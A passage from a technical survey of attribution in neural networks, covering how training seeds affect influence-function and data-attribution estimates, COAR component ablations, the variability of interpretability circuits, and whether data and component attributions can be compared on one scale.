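- The curvature of the training loss and the gradient of the removed example's loss are bounded and change smoothly with the weights.
- At the minima, the curvature in each direction is either zero or above some fixed positive value, and the removed example's gradient has no component in the flat directions.
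- Near the minima, an idealized version of training with infinitely small steps settles reliably and after a bounded distance.

Ordinary runs end after a finite number of updates, so they can only approximate these conditions. In the concrete experiment, the output hardly depended on the flat directions, so leaving that component out made little difference. The theorem also concerns only the rate of change as an example's weight starts to fall. Predicting the effect of removing the example completely still requires the straight-line approximation.

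The other theorem replaces the training program with an idealized distribution over weights, the Boltzmann distribution from physics. The probability density of the weights θ is proportional to

exp(−β[L(θ) − εℓₖ(θ)]),

where L is the training loss, ε is the amount by which the example's weight has fallen, and a larger β concentrates the probability on networks with a lower loss. Consider all smooth rules that move each network from θ to θ + εr(θ). For small ε and in the limit of large β, the rules that best reproduce the new distribution are those in which r equals the influence function at the global minima. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, divided by β.

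This result requires that the loss attains its minimum, that the density is well defined, that the first three derivatives of the losses are bounded, and that the curvature at the minima is again either zero or clearly positive. It also requires that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, which is true, for instance, if all the best networks fit the example perfectly.

The last assumption excludes an important effect of the data. If the example had a higher loss at some minima than at others, reducing its weight would move probability toward the networks at those minima, which small changes to each network can't represent. Dividing the divergence by β also makes any finite error in the share of networks at each minimum vanish in the limit. The theorem based on training runs doesn't cover such changes either, since it follows each run to its own minimum, so neither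 theorem shows whether influence functions can predict a change in the share of runs that reach each kind of solution.

### Runs that fall into separate groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found such changes when they trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture of training data. The training questions fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On the test sentences, a model that learned the grammatical rule would score 100%, and one that learned the word-order rule would score 0%.

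When 10% of the other training sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some networks scored 0% and others scored between 80% and 100%. Adding more of these sentences raised the share of networks that learned the grammatical rule, but some networks still learned the other rule when all the sentences favoured the grammatical one.

Very different sets of scores can have the same mean. On one mixture, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. If seven in ten of the six-layer networks had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their mean would also have been 70%, even though none of them scored 70%.

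When every network scores either 0% or 100%, the mean equals the share of successful runs and therefore determines the whole distribution, but only for someone who already knows that there are two groups. In general, with a share p of successful runs,

mean = p × (mean of successful runs) + (1 − p) × (mean of failed runs).

A change in the data can alter any of the three quantities, and their effects on the mean can cancel. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they varied model size in a counting task, training 250 seeds per size. Over some ranges, mean accuracy fell as the networks grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the mean of the successful runs kept rising.

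Grouped outcomes can also occur in larger models. Zhao and colleagues started from the half-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomized its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most networks scored near 0% because they didn't produce answers in the required format. With 10%, one group scored near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 networks scored around 25% or higher. The groups partly reflect whether a network had learned the answer format. Also, randomizing two parts of one pretrained model may not produce the same variation as training from scratch.

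With 10% MMLU questions, the networks' losses on the test questions also formed more than one group, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The groups therefore aren't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong. The training loss, however, had one smooth peak. The same networks can form groups on one output and not on another, so one has to check for groups on the output one wants to explain.

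Whether a run has succeeded can also depend on when training stops. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Some abilities appeared suddenly when a network learned which earlier words to use for the task, and the timing varied randomly. A run that appears to have failed may therefore only need more training, and data that delay an ability in every run would look like data that prevent it in some runs.

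The method of shifting each network has trouble with grouped outcomes. Suppose that removing some data lowers the share of successful runs from 60% to 50%. At least one run in ten must then go from success to failure, but most of the original networks are well inside one of the groups and have a response close to zero, so the shifted outputs would show almost no change. The few runs near the boundary may have very large responses, which makes an average over a small number of networks unreliable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments don't include a case in which the removed data are known to change the share of runs in each group.

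Panda and colleagues propose an alternative that has the same problem. They define a training example's influence by how easily someone could tell from a network's output whether the example had been left out. Describing this generally requires a curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed removals for each rate of false alarms. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the curve depends only on the difference between the means divided by σ. They argue that training leads to curves of this form because it is a long series of small updates, and that one number is therefore enough to rank examples. They estimate this number from the gradients in a single run.

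They treat training as a combination of separate steps, and the theorem for combining these steps gives only an upper limit on the influence in the final network. If each seed's output is either 0% or 100% and removing the data changes the share of seeds with each output, the curve consists of straight lines and doesn't have the assumed form. A single run also can't show how often other seeds would succeed. The method may still find influential data, and Panda and colleagues report that it identified texts planted to change the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B.

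### What it costs to measure a whole distribution

Predicting the distribution takes little extra computation once several networks and their responses are available. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that testing the predictions also takes almost no extra computation. The LDS tests only mean influence. Their generalization, distributional LDS, calculates the same rank correlation across subsets, but for variance or Wasserstein influence. In a preliminary benchmark, it separated attribution methods more clearly than the ordinary LDS. They recommend making it the default because it can use the same retraining runs as the ordinary LDS.

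The usual five runs per subset are too few to estimate a Wasserstein distance accurately. If outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the root mean square distance between two sets of five runs on the same data is 0.85σ, and between two sets of twenty it is still 0.48σ. On CIFAR-10, the choice of a random half of the training data typically moves the average output by 0.54σ. Part of the error is the same for every subset and doesn't affect the ranking, but the rest does. Vary and colleagues' correction to the ordinary LDS needs only two runs per subset, but two runs are too few to estimate the shape of each subset's distribution.

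If runs are normally distributed, detecting a change in their standard deviation takes half as many runs as detecting an equally large change in their mean. With R runs on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two standard deviations is about σ/√R, so a change of δ equals two standard errors when R = 4σ²/δ². A change of 0.1σ takes 400 runs on each side, compared with 800 for the mean. A change of 0.005σ, the size of a typical leave-one-out effect on the mean in CIFAR-10, takes 160,000.

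When outcomes fall into two groups, it takes about 200 runs on each side to detect a change in the share of successful runs from 50% to 60%. With 80 seeds, as in the question experiment, only changes of about 16 percentage points or more would be detectable at two standard errors. Measuring a distribution is therefore feasible for large changes to a small model's training data, but rarely for changes to single examples.

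Checking whether outcomes form groups takes far fewer runs, because it requires only networks trained on the full dataset. If 20% of seeds belong to a smaller group, the chance of missing that group is 33% with five runs and about 1% with twenty.

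## How repeatable are component effects, within one network and across training seeds?

Disabling part of a trained network, called an ablation, takes one forward pass, whereas measuring how the effect of training data varies between seeds can take hundreds of training runs. Repeating an ablation gives the same output, but the conclusions researchers draw from ablations are less repeatable. They depend on how researchers disable a component, which other components they disable with it, and which inputs and ablations they sample. A network trained with another seed may also have no matching component.

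### Predicting ablations

The method that Shah and colleagues developed is called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. It works like a datamodel, with components in place of training examples:

1. Choose a random set of components, for example a tenth of them, set their weights to zero, and record the network's margin on one test example.
2. Repeat this tens of thousands of times with new random sets.
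3. Fit a constant and one score per component by least squares, so that the constant plus the scores of the intact components comes as close as possible to the recorded margins.
4. Ablate new random sets and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual margins.

Shah and colleagues repeated this for many test examples and averaged the correlations. They also applied COAR to two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

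| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Ablations used for fitting | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, next word in children's stories | 64,512 weight rows | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 55,552 blocks of ten weight rows | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 |

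They also fitted scores for 82,944 weight rows in a vision transformer, using 200,000 ablations. They plot that correlation but don't give its value. It was higher than for any of the four simpler methods they tried.

No seed noise lowers these correlations, because the network is fixed and each ablation has one true result. A perfect predictor would reach 1. COAR falls short partly because components interact, which a sum of scores can't represent, and partly because it estimates the scores from a limited number of ablations. A rough calculation can separate the two causes. With p components and m ablations, and with ρ for the correlation that unlimited ablations would give, ordinary least squares should reach about

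ρ / √(1 + [p/(m − p)] × (1 − ρ²)/ρ²).

For the CIFAR-10 network, p/(m − p) is about 0.05, and the measured correlation of 0.74 implies a ρ of about 0.75. More ablations would therefore hardly raise the correlation, and most of its shortfall from 1 comes from interactions. The formula also predicts that using a fifth as many ablations would lower the correlation by 0.06, close to the drop of about 0.05 that Shah and colleagues report. For the ResNet-50, p/(m − p) is 0.29 and ρ is about 0.73, so part of its lower correlation is probably due to estimation error.

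By the same reasoning, scores fitted to two independent sets of ablations should correlate at about 0.96 for the ResNet-18 and 0.79 for the ResNet-50. So COAR's scores can change noticeably when they are refitted to new ablations of the same network, even though every ablation is exact.

More recent methods often look for the components that matter most instead of predicting the effects of random ablations. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns to rank components by importance. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components active, and replaces the signals of the others with those from a different prompt. It then adjusts the scores to better preserve the network's original answer. The method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of such methods, with 5.6 points against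 1.95 for the runner-up. These points can't be converted into COAR's correlations. They measure how much of the network's preference for the right answer remains as more components are kept, and they can exceed 1 because a partial network sometimes favors the right answer more strongly than the whole network does.

### Why a component has no single effect

The most direct way to score a component is to disable it alone and measure the change. Shah and colleagues did this for every filter in the ResNet-50, then summed the effects to predict the result of disabling 5% of the filters, about 1,100, at once. These predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results, compared with 0.65 for COAR. The single effects contained no measurement error, but they were measured with every other filter working, whereas the predictions were for many filters disabled together.

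Redundancy shows why. Suppose that two filters detect the same edge in a photograph, and the margin drops by 1 only if both are disabled. Disabling either one alone changes nothing, so each has a single effect of zero. In COAR's random ablations, disabling the first filter matters only when the second is disabled too. If each ablation disables a share α of the filters, this happens in a share α of the cases, and each filter gets a score of α:

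| Share of filters ablated | Score of each redundant filter |
|---|---|
| One filter at a time | 0 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 |

All four rows correctly describe the same two filters. Real networks contain such backups. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model (a layer that moves information between words), another layer partly compensated.

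The share of components ablated also affects how well COAR predicts. When its scores were fitted to 10% ablations of the CIFAR-10 network, its predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the effects of new 10% ablations, 0.70 for 12.5% ablations and 0.68 for 15%. In the ResNet-50, scores fitted to 5% ablations predicted small ablations better, and scores fitted to 10% ablations predicted large ones better. Larger ablations also leave less of the original behaviour to explain. Disabling 15% of the components made the ResNets much less accurate, though not the vision transformer.

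The ablation method mattered less in this case. Shah and colleagues got similar scores when they halved each chosen filter's signal instead of setting its weights to zero, and the scores from halving also predicted the results of zeroing. They tested this on one image classifier, with two related ways of weakening a filter. Studies of language models have compared more varied ablation methods and found larger differences.

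### Two analysts and one network

Many interpretability researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, or of connections between them (edges), that can perform a task when the rest of the network is ablated. A typical search runs the network on an ordinary prompt and on a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed to answer. It then replaces the signals on some edges in the ordinary run with those from the corrupted run and checks whether the network still gives the same answer.

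*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would find the same circuit in the same network. The network was GPT-2 small, and its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale combined six search methods with seven ablation methods, four measures of circuit quality and several other choices, all taken from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two.

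Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour is located and how widely it is distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers (41.1% of circuits), and the next most common placed it in the late layers (28.5%).

| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
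|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Measure of quality | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The seed in this experiment only selected which prompts the search used, and it had almost no effect on the statements.

The 73.2% figure overstates the disagreement about location, because the statements also cover circuit size, which several of the choices strongly affect. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. So the circuits give some information about where the behaviour is located, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably. The mix of circuits also affects the averages, because 52% of the surviving circuits came from one quality measure, instead of the planned 25%. These results come from one small model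 and one task.

### Different circuits that work the same way

Two circuits can overlap little and still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and condition, using new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

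The search tested edges one at a time and removed those that barely affected the model's output. Two circuits from the same band overlapped by 0.80 on average in the smallest model, but by only 0.39 in the largest. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so circuits in the largest model shared about 55% of theirs. Circuits from different bands overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 less than circuits from the same band. Someone who had searched only once per band might have mistaken the variation between searches for a difference in how the model processes rare and common words.

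Further tests didn't support that conclusion. Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits and added them to the core that all conditions shared. These edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81–97% as much as in their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in most of the conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that each rule used different components. The same procedure detected the difference.

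Redundancy can explain this pattern too. If either of two edges is enough, the search can remove whichever it tests first but must then keep the other. A small difference in the prompts may decide which one it keeps. Both resulting circuits work, so neither is the only correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) enumerated the possible circuits in very small networks and found that several could reproduce a network's behaviour without error.

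The choice of ablation method could also determine whether a small effect appeared. When Makou and colleagues used signals from corrupted prompts, the extra edges helped slightly more in their own condition than elsewhere. This difference was statistically significant in every model, but in none when they used average signals instead. The definition of what lies outside the circuit mattered even more. Some evaluations keep all outgoing connections of any component the circuit uses, rather than only the edges the search selected, which raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

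Mahale, by contrast, found that the behaviour of different circuits agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's κ = 0.015). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the circuits were selected differently. Makou and colleagues used one search method and kept circuits that recovered most of the model's accuracy. Mahale pooled circuits from many methods and quality measures, and about a third of those circuits had only ten edges. Circuits that perform the task well are more likely to work in the same way than fragments chosen by different criteria.

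### Keeping only the stable components

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) make circuits depend less on the chosen inputs by repeating the search on random subsets of those inputs. To find a circuit for crocodiles, for example, they start with a set of crocodile photographs, delete each one with probability q, and search for a circuit using the rest. They do this 1,000 times and keep only the components selected in more than a fraction τ of the searches, with a statistical margin to account for the limited number of searches.

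This gives a guarantee about other sets of photographs. Suppose that someone changes r photographs. With probability qʳ, the random deletions remove all the changed photographs, and the search then sees exactly what it would have seen before. A component's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ. It stays above one half as long as

τ − (1 − qʳ) ≥ 1/2.

Their usual settings for images were q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The left side is then 0.55 for r = 1 and 0.31 for r = 2, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph but not two. Larger sets of examples allow more deletion and therefore stronger guarantees.

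The resulting circuits were also smaller. In GPT-2 small, circuits for the name task kept 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% and still answered every prompt correctly. In a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, the circuits kept 34% of the components instead of 70%, and accuracy on images of the circuit's own class rose from 83% to 95%. That accuracy is weaker evidence, because a circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100%. On a set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network only 7%, so the circuits weren't reproducing the network's behaviour there.

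The guarantee applies to new photographs shown to the same network. Retraining the network with another seed could change every component, and no number of repeated searches on the original network would reveal this.

### Search seeds and training seeds

A paper on ablations may report results "across seeds" without having trained a second network. The seed may have selected the ablations, the prompts or the subsets of photographs. To keep these apart, let E(ξ, ω) be the estimated effect of some component in the network with training seed ξ, when the random choices of the search are ω. If ξ and ω are independent, the total variance of the estimate is

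Var(E) = mean over ξ of [variance over ω] + variance over ξ of [mean over ω].

The variance over ω is search noise and can be measured on one network. The variance over ξ is the real difference between networks, and measuring it takes several training runs.

Suppose the search noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the effect varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 searches on one network gives that network's effect with a standard error of 0.01, but the result is typically off by 0.5 as an estimate of the average over training seeds. One search on each of 25 networks would estimate that average with a standard error of about 0.1. This would take a quarter as many searches, but also 25 training runs if the networks didn't already exist.

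Mahale's experiments and those of Anani and colleagues vary the search but keep each network fixed. Makou and colleagues compared five language models from separate training runs, but the models also differed in size and layout, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training seed.

### Matching components by what they do

Comparing effects across training seeds requires deciding which components correspond, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. The order of the heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, is also arbitrary because the layer adds their outputs. The exception is fine-tuning several copies of the same pretrained network. Unit 17 is then the same unit in every copy at the start, and its number remains a reasonable label unless training changes it a great deal.

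To compare two networks trained from scratch, researchers usually match units by their activations (their outputs). They run both networks on the same inputs, correlate each unit in one with each unit in the other, and look for the pairing with the highest total correlation. This is more informative than comparing weights directly, because a unit's incoming weights are meaningful only relative to the order of the units in the previous layer.

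The best match can look convincing by chance. With 100 independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a researcher compares a unit with 512 unrelated candidates, the highest correlation will be around 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose pairs on one set of inputs and check them on another. Matching units by the size of their ablation effects and then reporting that the effects agree would be circular, since the matching selected for agreement.

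One-to-one matching also fails when networks use different numbers of components for the same function. An ear detector in one network may correspond to two redundant ear detectors in another. Disabling the single detector lowers the margin, while disabling just one of the two changes little, even though both networks rely on ears equally. The effects are comparable only if the researcher disables all the ear detectors in each network.

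Even perfectly matched units can respond differently to some kinds of ablation. Many units pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Setting the unit's weights to zero has the same effect in both versions, but adding noise of a fixed size to its outgoing weights has twice the effect in the rescaled version, because the noise multiplies a signal twice as strong. Experiments that use noise should therefore adjust it for the strength of each unit's signal before comparing networks.

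### The same task learned by different networks

The clearest comparisons of independently trained networks come from small mathematical tasks where researchers can work out the possible solutions. One example is clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at n. A network can place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It can then add two numbers by adding their angles.

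Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader family of such tasks, in which networks combine elements of a mathematical group. They found that the networks used the same general algorithm, based on representations of the group. The frequencies in clock arithmetic are the simplest case of these representations. But which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied from seed to seed.

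Frequency is a better label than unit number for comparing networks, because frequency 5 means the same thing in every network. The average effect of disabling frequency 5 is therefore well defined, but it may not describe any single network. If a quarter of the networks use frequency 5 and disabling it lowers their margins by 8, the average drop across all networks is 2, although each network's drop is either 8 or 0. Disabling whichever frequencies each network uses is a different ablation, which measures how much the networks depend on the general algorithm.

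Networks can also differ in the algorithm itself. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two ways in which small networks solve clock arithmetic. One, which they call the Clock, multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the sum of their angles. The other, the Pizza, averages the two points. Writing w for 2πk/n, the average lies along the direction w(a + b)/2, at a distance from the centre of

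|cos(w(a − b)/2)|.

When the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the center and has no direction, so a Pizza network needs several frequencies to handle the cases where one fails. Small changes to the settings or the initial weights could determine whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and some networks used several algorithms in parallel. The same ablation should affect the two differently, because the Clock needs attention to multiply the coordinates, whereas the Pizza works with attention that always weights both numbers equally. Replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones should therefore damage a Clock network much more than a Pizza network.

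Whether two networks count as using the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different solutions are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Analysts can also describe similar networks differently. Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used subgroups instead to explain networks trained to combine permutations, one of the tasks that Chughtai and colleagues had studied. A disagreement between two papers therefore does not by itself show that the training seed changed the algorithm.

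### Neurons and circuits in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared individual neurons in language models trained with five different seeds. They correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and called a neuron universal if it had a close counterpart in the other networks. To correct for chance matches, they subtracted the correlations that remained after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal. Many of those had a recognizable role, such as responding to a particular kind of word or making the model more or less certain of its next word.

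For the other 95–99% of neurons, there is no clear basis for averaging the effect of "the same neuron" over seeds. Other networks may still carry the same information spread across several neurons, which a comparison of single neurons would miss. Similar activations also don't guarantee similar ablation effects, because two neurons may respond to the same words when only one of them has a backup.

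Larger parts of a network may be easier to compare. Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for several tasks through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Each circuit's algorithm stayed largely the same, but the heads that carried it out changed. A head's number therefore does not always identify its role, even within one training run. The study compared checkpoints and model sizes, so it is only indirect evidence about training seeds.

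None of these studies reports how much the effect of disabling a matched neuron or head in a language model varies between training seeds. Measuring this would take little computation, because van der Wal and colleagues have already trained ten networks at each of five model sizes. Someone could choose a role, find the heads that perform it in each network, check them on separate prompts, and disable them. With ten networks, the standard error of the average effect would be about a third of the standard deviation between networks. The estimate of that standard deviation would have a standard error of roughly a quarter of its value, if the effects are normally distributed.

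### What can be averaged

Whole layers don't need to be matched between networks, so the average effect of disabling the third layer over 20 training seeds is well defined. But this measurement is crude, because removing an entire layer disturbs everything after it, and the third layer may have different functions in different networks.

Some summaries of a layer also don't depend on the order of its units, so they can be averaged across networks. Examples are the largest effect in the third layer, the number of units with an effect above 0.1, and the whole list of effects sorted by size. In the invented cat example, if the ear detector has the largest effect in its layer in every network, the average largest effect is 1.5, even though the detector is unit 17 in one network and unit 40 in another. Such averages show whether computation is concentrated in a few units or spread across many,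 but not whether the most important units do the same thing in each network. One can also average the accuracy of COAR's predictions over training seeds by fitting separate scores for each network.

To average the effects of components that play a given role, such as detecting ears or copying a repeated word, a researcher must choose a test for that role before looking at the ablation effects, and must report how many networks have no component that passes. Leaving those networks out gives the average effect where the role exists, while counting them as zero gives the average effect for the training algorithm. If 12 of 20 networks contain an ear detector and its mean effect in those networks is 1.5, the average over all 20 is 0.9.

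Scores for individual filters or weight rows generally can't be averaged across networks trained from scratch, but they can be useful for one network. Shah and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on data in which half of the aeroplane pictures contained a small blue square. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%, because the network had learned to associate the square with aeroplanes. Using COAR's scores, they found 25 filters whose removal raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most one percentage point. Someone who retrained the classifier from another seed would have to calculate new scores.

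## Can data and component attributions be compared on one scale?

COAR scores filters in the same way that datamodels score training images, and researchers judge both by the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Seed noise distorts comparisons between the two correlations, but researchers can correct for it. Comparing the effect of removing some training images with the effect of disabling some filters is harder, and fixing the seed removes only some of the obstacles.

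### The case for a common scale

Zhang and colleagues argue for treating data and component attribution together, along with feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, such as the pixels of a photograph. In their framework, every attribution method starts from a model's output on a test example and looks for a function that scores each feature, training example or component. They say the three types differ only in which of these they score.

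Their main evidence is that the three fields have developed the same techniques. One technique is to remove something and measure the change in the model's output, for instance by covering part of a photograph, leaving out a training example or overwriting a component. Another uses gradients to estimate that change without removing anything. A third fits a linear predictor to the results of many removals, as LIME does for features, datamodels for training examples and COAR for components.

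The fields also test their scores in similar ways. In what Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual evaluation, researchers compare the scores with the actual effects of removing the scored elements. They can keep only the highest-scoring elements and check whether the output stays the same, which measures fidelity, or remove those elements and check whether the output changes. Zhang and colleagues class the LDS as a sophisticated measure of fidelity. On this view, the LDS of a data attribution method and the correlation that Shah and colleagues report for COAR are two versions of one test.

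The argument is convincing about techniques and has practical uses. For example, influence functions rely on second derivatives, which researchers have hardly tried for component attribution. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a correlation of 0.7 means the same thing for every type of attribution. That would require the true values to be of the same kind.

In the notation used earlier, most data attribution methods predict the mean of F(S′, ξ, 0) over ξ, a property of the training algorithm. Component attribution methods predict F(S, ξ, a) for one particular ξ, a property of one network. The two types therefore differ in more than whether they score data or components. Zhang and colleagues come close to this point when they suggest that data attribution may approximate a model's weights as a function of the training data, while component attribution approximates its predictions as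 a function of the components. The weights also depend on the seed, but once training has fixed them, the seed has no further effect.

Their discussion of randomness doesn't address this difference. They describe a consistency problem, in which the same method gives different scores with different seeds, and they recommend more deterministic methods and stability guarantees. These would reduce noise in the method, such as the noise from TRAK's random compression matrix, but not the noise in the retrained outputs, which would remain even if the method were fully deterministic.

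They also count the choice between zero, mean and random perturbations as a source of inconsistency, since these "should theoretically produce similar results". But each choice defines a different effect, so two correct scores can differ. In their section on alternative views, they consider whether the fields would do better separately, whether other classifications are more useful, and whether communities mean different things by attribution, but not whether the true values are comparable.

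### How noise can reverse a ranking

Correcting for seed noise can reverse the ranking of a data attribution method and a component attribution method. Suppose the data method has a correlation of 0.40 with the outputs of single retrained networks, and the component method has a correlation of 0.70 with the results of ablations. If λ is 3.43, the median that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect data method would reach only about 0.48. By the attenuation formula, the data method's noise-free correlation is 0.40 × √(1 + 3.43), or about 0.84. The component method's correlation stays at 0.70 because the ablation results contain no seed noise.

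Which method appears to be better also depends on how many retraining runs the researchers average for each subset:

| Runs per subset | Data method | Component method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The data method first scores higher than the component method at eight runs, although neither method has changed. With the usual five runs, a reader would still draw the wrong conclusion about which method is better.

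The size of the correction depends on the setting. At the median λ for the fine-tuned GPT-2 model, 0.39, the correction raises a measured correlation of 0.40 to only 0.47, and the component method still has the higher correlation. The ranking reverses only if λ is above about 2.1, so a researcher has to estimate λ for the networks and test examples being studied rather than use a value from another setting.

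Even the corrected numbers measure accuracy on different tasks. One method predicts the results of training on random halves of the data, and the other predicts the results of disabling, say, a tenth of the filters. Interactions may limit the accuracy of a sum of scores more in one task than in the other. For COAR on the CIFAR-10 network, unlimited ablations would raise the correlation only to about 0.75, according to the estimate in the previous section. If the same limit applied here, a component method at 0.70 would be close to the best that any sum of scores could achieve. The data method would still predict its target more accurately than the component method predicts its own, but that wouldn't make it the better-designed method.

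### When the average describes no network

Noise correction also assumes that the average over seeds is the quantity of interest. Suppose a network can solve a task by rule A or rule B, and half of all seeds lead to each. The measured output is 1 if the network uses A and 0 if it uses B. Without the training data that leads networks to learn A, every network learns B. In the networks that use A, a researcher can also disable the components that implement it.

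| Network | Trained on all data | Trained without the data behind A | Data effect | Trained on all data, A's components disabled | Component effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Learned rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Now suppose a researcher takes the data effect from a method that predicts averages, which gives 0.5, and measures the component effect in a network that learned A, which gives 1. In that network, the two effects are equal, because removing the data and disabling the components both lower the output from 1 to 0. But from the mismatched numbers, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the components matter twice as much as the data, or that half of the components' effect came from something other than the data. In a network that learned B, the same comparison would give 0.5 for the data and 0 for the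 components, and the researcher would conclude that the data matter more.

More retraining runs would not help, because 0.5 is the correct average. Correcting a correlation for attenuation would not help either, because it only shows more precisely how well a method predicts that average. The correction treats the differences between seeds as measurement error, but here they are the main fact about the networks. Such splits do occur in practice, as when Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on the same sentences and some learned a grammatical rule while others learned a word-order rule.

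### Three designs

There are three main ways to set up a fairer comparison, and they are suited to different questions.

| Design | Question | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the seed for both effects | What did these data do to this network's output, and what does this component do to it? | The original training program, data and random choices, and the compute to retrain |
| Average both effects over seeds | What do these data, and components with this role, do on average under this training algorithm? | Many networks, a rule for matching components, and a way to treat networks without a match |
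| Correct the data attribution score for noise | How accurately does each method predict its own target? | At least two independent training runs per subset, and enough subsets to estimate λ |

With a fixed seed, the data and component effects are both changes from the same starting value, F(S, ξ, 0), and there is no need to match components across seeds. In the two-rule example, both effects are 1 for a network that learned A and 0 for one that learned B. MAGIC can predict the data effect for a fixed seed if training is smooth enough.

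If training is not smooth, the measured data effect may have little to do with the content of the removed examples. As a control, the researcher can remove several random sets of the same number of examples. If these removals change the output about as much as the original removal did, the researcher has mostly measured how easily the training run diverges. Component ablation doesn't have this problem because it doesn't change the training run.

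Averaging over seeds suits someone who plans to train new networks. In the two-rule example, both averages are 0.5 only if the researcher counts the component effect as zero in networks that never learned A. Leaving those networks out raises the average component effect to 1, so the two averages differ again. Reporting that each effect is 1 in half the networks and 0 in the other half is more informative than either average.

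The two averages also differ in precision. With R independent runs on each dataset, the average data effect has a standard error of σ√(2/R), where σ is again the output's standard deviation across seeds. An ablation compares each network with itself, so the average component effect over R networks has a standard error of τ/√R, where τ is the standard deviation of the component effect. If σ is 1, τ is 0.5 and R is 20, the standard errors are 0.32 for the data effect and 0.11 for the component effect. An estimated effect of 0.3 would then be statistically significant for the component but not for the data, even if the true averages were equal. Estimating the data effect as precisely as the component effect would take eight times as many runs on each dataset.

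Noise correction takes the least extra work, since two runs per subset can be enough. It makes the accuracy scores fairer, but the data method still predicts an average over seeds, while the component method predicts the behavior of one network. Noise correction is therefore suitable for comparing how well the methods work, but not for comparing how much the data and the components matter.

### Retraining lets a network relearn

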